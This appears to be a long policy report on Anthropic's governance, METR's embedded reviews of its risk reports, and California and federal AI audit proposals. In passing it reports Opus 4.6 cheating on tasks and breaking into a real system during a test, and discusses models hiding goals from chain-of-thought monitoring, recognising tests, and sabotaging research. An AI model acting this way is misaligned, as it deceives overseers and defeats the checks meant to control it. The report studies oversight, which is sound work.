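The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to limit commercial pressure on Anthropic. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they can generally choose most of the board. A board they chose could refuse to release a dangerous model even if shareholders wanted the revenue. But thezvi, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. He expects the founders to run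 the company until enough of them leave, when the trust would take over.

This structure protects a cautious management from impatient shareholders, but it would protect a reckless management equally well. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. A shareholder worried about safety can sell, ask questions, vote in the minority or sue.

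Some shareholders can also sue over the company's public purpose. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can bring such a suit only if they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion at the offering price, so the listing made it far easier to qualify, with about 24,100 shares at $83 being enough.

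Winning would still be difficult, because directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. People affected by Anthropic's conduct can bring this kind of suit only if they hold enough shares, and no attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like those Delaware and California made with OpenAI.

### Candour or boilerplate

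The State of AI argues that the filing changed the status of Anthropic's warnings about existential risk. For years the company could make them with little consequence, and they helped it stand out as the careful developer. In a prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to buyers, its statements carried the threat of liability. Speaking about disclosure more generally, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told the Associated Press that the rules oblige companies to set out risks clearly so that people can decide whether to take part.

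Long lists of risks are normal in share offerings, according to Jay Ritter, who studies them at the University of Florida and is quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers have good reason to add warnings, since an extra paragraph takes little effort and leaving one out may lose a lawsuit. thezvi calls most such filings repetitious boilerplate that nobody will read, and complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The filing's wording, "could pose", is milder than Dario Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan puts at a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

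Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic priced them above its expected range of $70 to $78, and they rose 17% on the first day. Investors may still have read the warnings. Anthropic had been issuing similar ones for years, so the price may already have reflected them, and a buyer can believe that AI is dangerous and still expect the company to make a lot of money.

Both sides are right about different parts of the filing. The threat of liability works best on statements about the past, because those can be false. Anthropic had to describe carefully what its four models did, and an investor can compare that description with logs if a case reaches court. A warning that safeguards may fail can hardly be false, and readers can't tell from it whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. Investors would learn more from a few pages explaining which safeguards had failed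 in testing, how often, and what the company had changed than from another fifty pages about what might go wrong.

Liability may also make Anthropic less open elsewhere. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) highlights the company's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The risk of litigation, like California's lawsuit against OpenAI, may tempt a developer to leave awkward findings out of its model reports and research papers.

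Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects instead that Anthropic counts harm to other people only as a risk to itself. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering the harm its products could do to everyone else, including who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have served the people they affect, but it does not require an outside check. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results. His proposal would give the public better information, but unless legislators also gave someone outside the company the right to challenge a false statement, Anthropic would have much less to fear from an error in the Public Risk Statement than from one in its prospectus.

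## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Shareholders can sue Anthropic over a false statement about safety, but securities law does not provide for anyone to check the company's tests beforehand. Anthropic has invited outsiders to do some of that checking. METR, the non-profit evaluator that studied the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company with access close to that of its own staff.

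In these reviews Anthropic writes the argument and METR judges whether the evidence supports it. METR had published five by early November 2026.

| Published | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw in private | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, written answers, one interview | A check before publication, informally limited to confidential details |
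| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 poses a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redactions and a general veto |
| May 2026 | The risk that Opus 4.6 causes a catastrophe by automating research is very low | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up talks, internal review, some monitoring results | Redactions and a general veto |
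| October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | The internal version of the report | Redactions and a general veto |
| November 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from research automated by July's models is low | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews | Redaction of anything non-public |

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time. The disagreements were about whether Anthropic had given good enough reasons for it.

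### The pilot review

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. It dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly spoil safety research or poison its successors' training data.

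According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing its review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This was a weak check, and a developer determined to deceive METR could probably have done so. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

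Written questions achieved more, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Safety researchers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This looks like an honest mistake, since Anthropic found and disclosed the contrary evidence itself, but the company might not have looked if METR hadn't asked.

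METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals, or recognise a test, without putting this into words. In that case, neither its chain of thought nor the tests would reveal much. METR considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities and agreed that the risk was low.

### Opus 4.6 and the missing evidence

METR had more doubts about the next model, Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model recognised its test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed worse. In its own tests, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating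 in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though its procedures for the two were not identical.

Anthropic's private answers did not always help its case. It told METR that an experiment testing how well the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

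METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release Opus 4.6, and nobody will have it for a model that a developer uses only internally.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The disagreement in May was about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

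Eleven employees answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, and four moved to "unlikely". The company said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

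METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises several objections. The simplest is that the fifth employee never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had in effect counted the missing answer as a no. METR said it would have been accurate to report that fifteen employees gave a low answer after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

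The wording of the answer options was a bigger problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all sixteen employees would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 49% or 1%. Anthropic could not conclude from those answers that the risk was *very* low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic had also followed up only with people who gave alarming answers. Someone who had misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely" would have had no chance to correct it, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But the survey introduced a table of questions as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.

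METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The trial suggests that people overrate AI's help, which would make Anthropic's employees too alarmed. Even so, it gives little reason to trust a survey as the main evidence.

METR (2026) explained that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report to rely on. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. METR published one review of the original report and another that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could still see what had been wrong.

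### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR also warned in May that ruling out full automation was not enough. Research might still accelerate dramatically if AI ran and analysed all the experiments while people kept choosing the direction. By the autumn this possibility had become the main question.

METR first reviewed another part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was issued in August. That part covers the chance that models act against their developer's wishes where the stakes are high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as "relatively lightweight", because they saw only the internal version of the report. thezvi summarised the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic listed among the chapter's limitations that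 models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which was METR's complaint in March.

The November review drew on much more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use inside Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

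The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, by her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

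METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

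The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Anthropic could have disclosed both without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced the embedded team on 15 October 2026, a month after Dario Amodei proposed bringing evaluators into AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information would help attackers or competitors. It therefore shows that information to evaluators, who can publish their conclusions and some of the evidence.

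The six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

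The exclusion of architecture may matter most for safety. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, because that computation could include reasoning that nobody can read. Whether a model can do this depends partly on its architecture, so METR may have to take Anthropic's word on a point that affects how far anyone can trust the chain of thought.

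Privileged material could include internal investigations of incidents, as in California's case against OpenAI.

METR is at the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly |
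| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as at the second level |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. An evaluator's level affects how far readers can rely on its review, because a developer that can refuse permission to publish can suppress an unfavourable one.

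### Who decides what gets published

In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to CNA, the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. If a new training method makes a model twice as good at hacking, a reviewer needs the method to explain the danger, but competitors would want to copy it. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

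On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for such work. Under these terms, developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators would be able to tell readers about redactions and limits on their access.

Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It may still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may describe and criticise without revealing the removed text. METR had wanted this change since at least March, when it wrote that it aimed to limit Anthropic's review to redactions. Anthropic never used the veto to block any of the published reviews, and it had let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if either had not appeared. But a reviewer that knows the developer can block its work may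 soften its criticism without being asked.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the November review, states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), which announced that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators, is therefore right about METR's conclusions but not about all the evidence behind them.

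Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was describing.

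McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide techniques, but a weaker reason to hide information that would show outsiders how fast Anthropic is progressing without revealing how. The public cannot judge how much of the redacted material falls into each group, and METR can only describe the material in general terms.

McCandlish also said that this work was separate from the embedded team. The terms for this work let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the October arrangement is supposed to limit redactions to narrow categories. The embedded team's first report will therefore be a better test of whether the categories are narrow, which they are not if METR again has to withhold most of its best evidence.

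### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that the comparison "works against them", because large banks get whole teams with decades of practice. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* also quotes his view that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up.

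In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, or one for every 4,000 of the bank's roughly 260,000 employees. METR's six evaluators would match that ratio at a company of 24,000 people, and Anthropic almost certainly employs fewer, so the team is not small by this measure. But the amount of material to check depends more on what the models do than on how many people the company employs. In one investigation in 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, or about 80 million for each member of the METR team.

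METR and bank examiners differ much more in their legal powers. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Their agency can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to stop a practice. METR can only ask questions and publish its findings. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover a lie told to METR, but only the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty for it.

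The law also lets a bank show examiners privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Anthropic has no such protection if it shows privileged documents to METR, so it has a sound reason to withhold them. A legislature that wanted evaluators to see more could extend the protection to documents shared with them.

A regulator assigns its own examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Reuters reported that experts think this threatens evaluators' independence, because a developer can pick reviewers it expects to be lenient. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic promoted it to the highest level after METR had called the company's evidence inadequate.

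No law requires Anthropic to keep METR as an evaluator, and the White House accord, which Anthropic cites in its announcement, is not binding. Banks, by contrast, cannot dismiss their examiners, although some have changed their legal status to get a different regulator.

The METR arrangement is better than bank supervision in one respect, which is that METR publishes its findings, while bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential and the bank's customers never see them. Bank examiners can also fail despite their legal powers and permanent presence. Those at JPMorgan did not prevent the "London Whale" trades of 2012, which lost the bank more than $6 billion, and a Senate inquiry later found that the bank had withheld information from them.

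### What the access is worth

The best argument for the arrangement is that outsiders' questions have already led Anthropic to find things it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four break-ins the company later reported to investors. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the scan had overlooked, which contained the fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The search of 481 million transcripts followed and found nothing else as serious.

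In an earlier review in March, METR took comfort from the lack of major incidents in the model's public use. By then, an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system during a test, and apparently nobody at Anthropic or METR knew. METR's statement was still true, because the break-in happened before the model's release. But a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence if the developer has not searched thoroughly for them.

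Krell's objection about numbers still stands, although METR may be able to send more people because it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. Krell proposes judging Anthropic by whether the embedded team grows as the models become more capable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If only METR can run a test, other researchers have to trust its result much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

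Access also creates risks for the developer. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. This is a stronger reason for strict security rules for evaluators than for control over their conclusions.

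Donations fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It accepts free use of their models, which it relies on for some of its research. It depends on the companies even more for access. A harsh report could lead Anthropic to end the arrangement, and METR would then lose the information that makes its reviews more useful than those of other critics. METR could disclose the loss publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic, but it could not force the company to restore access.

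## California's auditor laws and the proposal for audit assurance levels

Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, agreed the terms of its access and can end the arrangement. California began to regulate who may do this kind of work when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The laws set rules for AI auditors, who check a developer's practices against a stated standard using non-public information, but do not specify how much of that information an auditor must see. In January, a group of researchers had proposed four levels to describe this access, which would show readers how far they can rely on an audit.

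Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise.

### Registration and recognition

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether OpenAI follows its safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. An organisation that only tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon may fall outside the definition and could continue without registering.

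The law's main rules on independence are these:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself.
- An auditor may not assess its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the developer.
- Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject as an employee of the developer.
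- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text allows an auditor to apply to the developer days after signing a favourable report and join its staff a few weeks later.

The auditor's report must give the scope of the audit, the results and the documents that support them. It must propose remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the developer followed its own safety standards on the matters within the audit's scope. It must also describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which is especially useful because a finding of no problems means little if the developer refused to show the auditor many of its systems.

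However, the auditor has to give this report only to the developer. The law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so a developer can publicize only favorable reports. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, so an investigator with a subpoena could still obtain them.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the rules on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

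SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier. The state will recognise auditors as "independent verification organisations" if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's procedures for suspending or ending recognition must take account of factors including conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Recognised organisations must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

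Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing the laws, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the laws | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| State publishes its criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| State opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors may no longer conduct covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

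Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of the new deadlines. His successor could rescind the order, and the state's Government Operations Agency would then have to meet only the dates in the laws.

Legislators had considered including more detail about the audits in the law. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 describes assessments under an "advanced safety standard", and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that a state body would have developed standards for assessing AI models. The enacted law leaves working groups to identify standards, and these groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

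### How an audit could affect a lawsuit

SB 813 gives developers one modest reason to commission a voluntary audit. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the fact that an audit was performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

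The clause does not specify which side an audit helps. Suppose a hospital sues a developer after an AI agent shuts down the hospital's computers. The developer could show the jury that a recognised organisation had audited its safeguards six months earlier, as evidence that it had been careful. But if the auditor had recommended tighter limits on agents and the developer had ignored the advice, the hospital could use the audit report to show that the developer knew of a precaution and had not taken it.

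A developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to commission an audit. The companies most willing to pay for audits may be the ones with the least to hide, and in that case we could learn little about unaudited developers from an audited developer's good result.

The first version of SB 813 offered developers much more in return for certification. If a state-approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. This would have encouraged audits, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to prefer lenient certifiers.

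### Bills that would require audits

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. They would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and let the Attorney General see the full version on request. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes Newsom's objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems.

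LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that Newsom's September 2026 order revived parts of that bill. The order asked officials to study whether large developers should have to host verification organisations in their offices, and whether their safety frameworks, model reports and risk assessments should be independently verified. The resulting proposals, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The Legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

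In Congress, the main proposal for compulsory audits is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the California Republican Jay Obernolte drafted in July. It would require two kinds of check:

- *A compliance audit.* Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. This would apply to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
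- *An assessment of adequacy.* Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also face a federally licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough.

The assessment of adequacy would fill a large gap, because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly. But under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to measure that reliably. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $1 billion and the model passes, but if it is one in 100, the expected cost is $100 billion and the model fails. An honest auditor might be unable to tell which probability is closer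 to the truth.

The bill also has an unusual penalty for auditors. A verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives auditors a good reason to examine models thoroughly, but also a reason to list every conceivable deficiency, as lawyers do with risk factors in a share offering.

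Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote on the bill. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require developers to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

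### Four levels of assurance

If a law required only "an audit", either a week of testing or a year of work with full access to the company could satisfy it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose labelling every audit with which of four AI Assurance Levels it reached. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, relies less on what the company says and can draw broader conclusions.

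| Level | Access | Taken on trust | What the auditor may conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough to examine a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Mostly how that system behaves | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information, about the company as well as its models | Less of what the company states | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks well | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
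| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company is not running a determined deception | A firmer judgement of the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to expose a determined deception | Nothing whose falsehood would change the result | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The entry on trust for level 3 is an inference. Brundage and colleagues say auditors can rule out important deception only at level 4, so an auditor at level 3 must still assume there is none.

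The January assessment of current practice may already be slightly out of date. METR's embedded team at Anthropic, which started work in the autumn, sees much of what employees see, and that access looks closer to level 2 than level 1.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can do harm without being released, and because a test of one model reveals little about how a company makes decisions. They also want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, since a company may change a model or its safeguards within days of an audit.

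### One claim at each level

A developer might announce that no model above its risk threshold is in use inside the company. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check this, because California receives only confidential summaries about internal use. To verify the claim, an auditor needs a complete list of the models in use and a sound test of each one. The illustration below shows what each assurance level might involve.

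At assurance level 1, the developer gives the auditor a model and describes it as the most capable one in use. The auditor tests it, compares the score with the threshold and reads the developer's own results. It can then report that this model was below the threshold on the day of the test. But the auditor has to take the developer's word on most of what the public wanted to know, which is whether anyone at the company is using a more capable model.

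At level 2, the auditor asks for a list of every model in use, interviews researchers from several teams and reads the records of who approved what. It also compares the list with records of computing power use. If one training run used three times as much computing power as any listed model, the auditor would ask what that run produced.

A missing model matters more than a small sample. Suppose a company uses 40 models and one is above the threshold. If the auditor picks eight at random from a complete list, the chance of including the dangerous one is:

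8 / 40 = 20%

Testing 20 of the 40 models would raise the chance of finding the dangerous one to 50%, and testing all 40 would raise it to 100%. But if the company left the dangerous model off the list, the auditor could test the other 39 and never find it. A Level 2 audit would catch an accidental omission fairly often, but it might miss a deliberate one if the company also edited its computing records.

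An auditor at level 3 would take records directly from the computers instead of asking employees for them. Software could monitor every cluster the company was known to use and alert the auditor when someone started an unlisted model, so the finding would stay current instead of describing a single week. The auditor would still have to trust that the company had not hidden a cluster or tampered with the monitoring.

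A Level 4 audit would have to work even against a company that had done both. The auditor might need to account for every advanced chip the company owned or rented, using suppliers' records as well as the company's, and obtain proof of what those chips had run. Nobody can yet do this reliably at the scale of a frontier developer without exposing the secrets the company most wants to protect.

Even a level 4 audit could leave the public with a false sense of safety. The auditor might confirm that every model was below a threshold that the developer had set far too high. Level 4 rules out deception by the company, but a model that recognised the test could still mislead an honest developer and a diligent auditor.

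### Access to models, information and time

A separate proposal, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), deals with the tests themselves. It divides an evaluator's access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it about the model, and how long it has to test the model.

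Evaluators often get little access or time. Many have only "black-box" access, meaning they can put questions to the model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations run for more than 20 working days. In a few days, an evaluator can run tests it has already written, but it needs longer to design new ones or to find out whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test had a bug.

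Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels.

| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
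| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

An evaluator that can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests learns what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Deeper access also reduces false alarms, since the evaluator can rerun tests and has more context for the results.

The three levels are meant to make the EU's Code of Practice more specific, since it requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. A developer that offered AL1 for a model with striking new abilities would then have to explain why it had chosen the lowest level.

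Developers reasonably worry that an evaluator with deep access could leak valuable secrets. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. They also worry that supervising evaluators takes up the time of staff who may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues propose measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a staff member who deals with the evaluators. These look adequate for most purposes, though a leak of the model's weights would be irreversible.

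Access levels and assurance levels measure different things. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model knows that model very well but may know nothing about the other 39 in the example above.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan that they choose their words carefully so that developers will invite them back, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears that letting developers pay their own auditors could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

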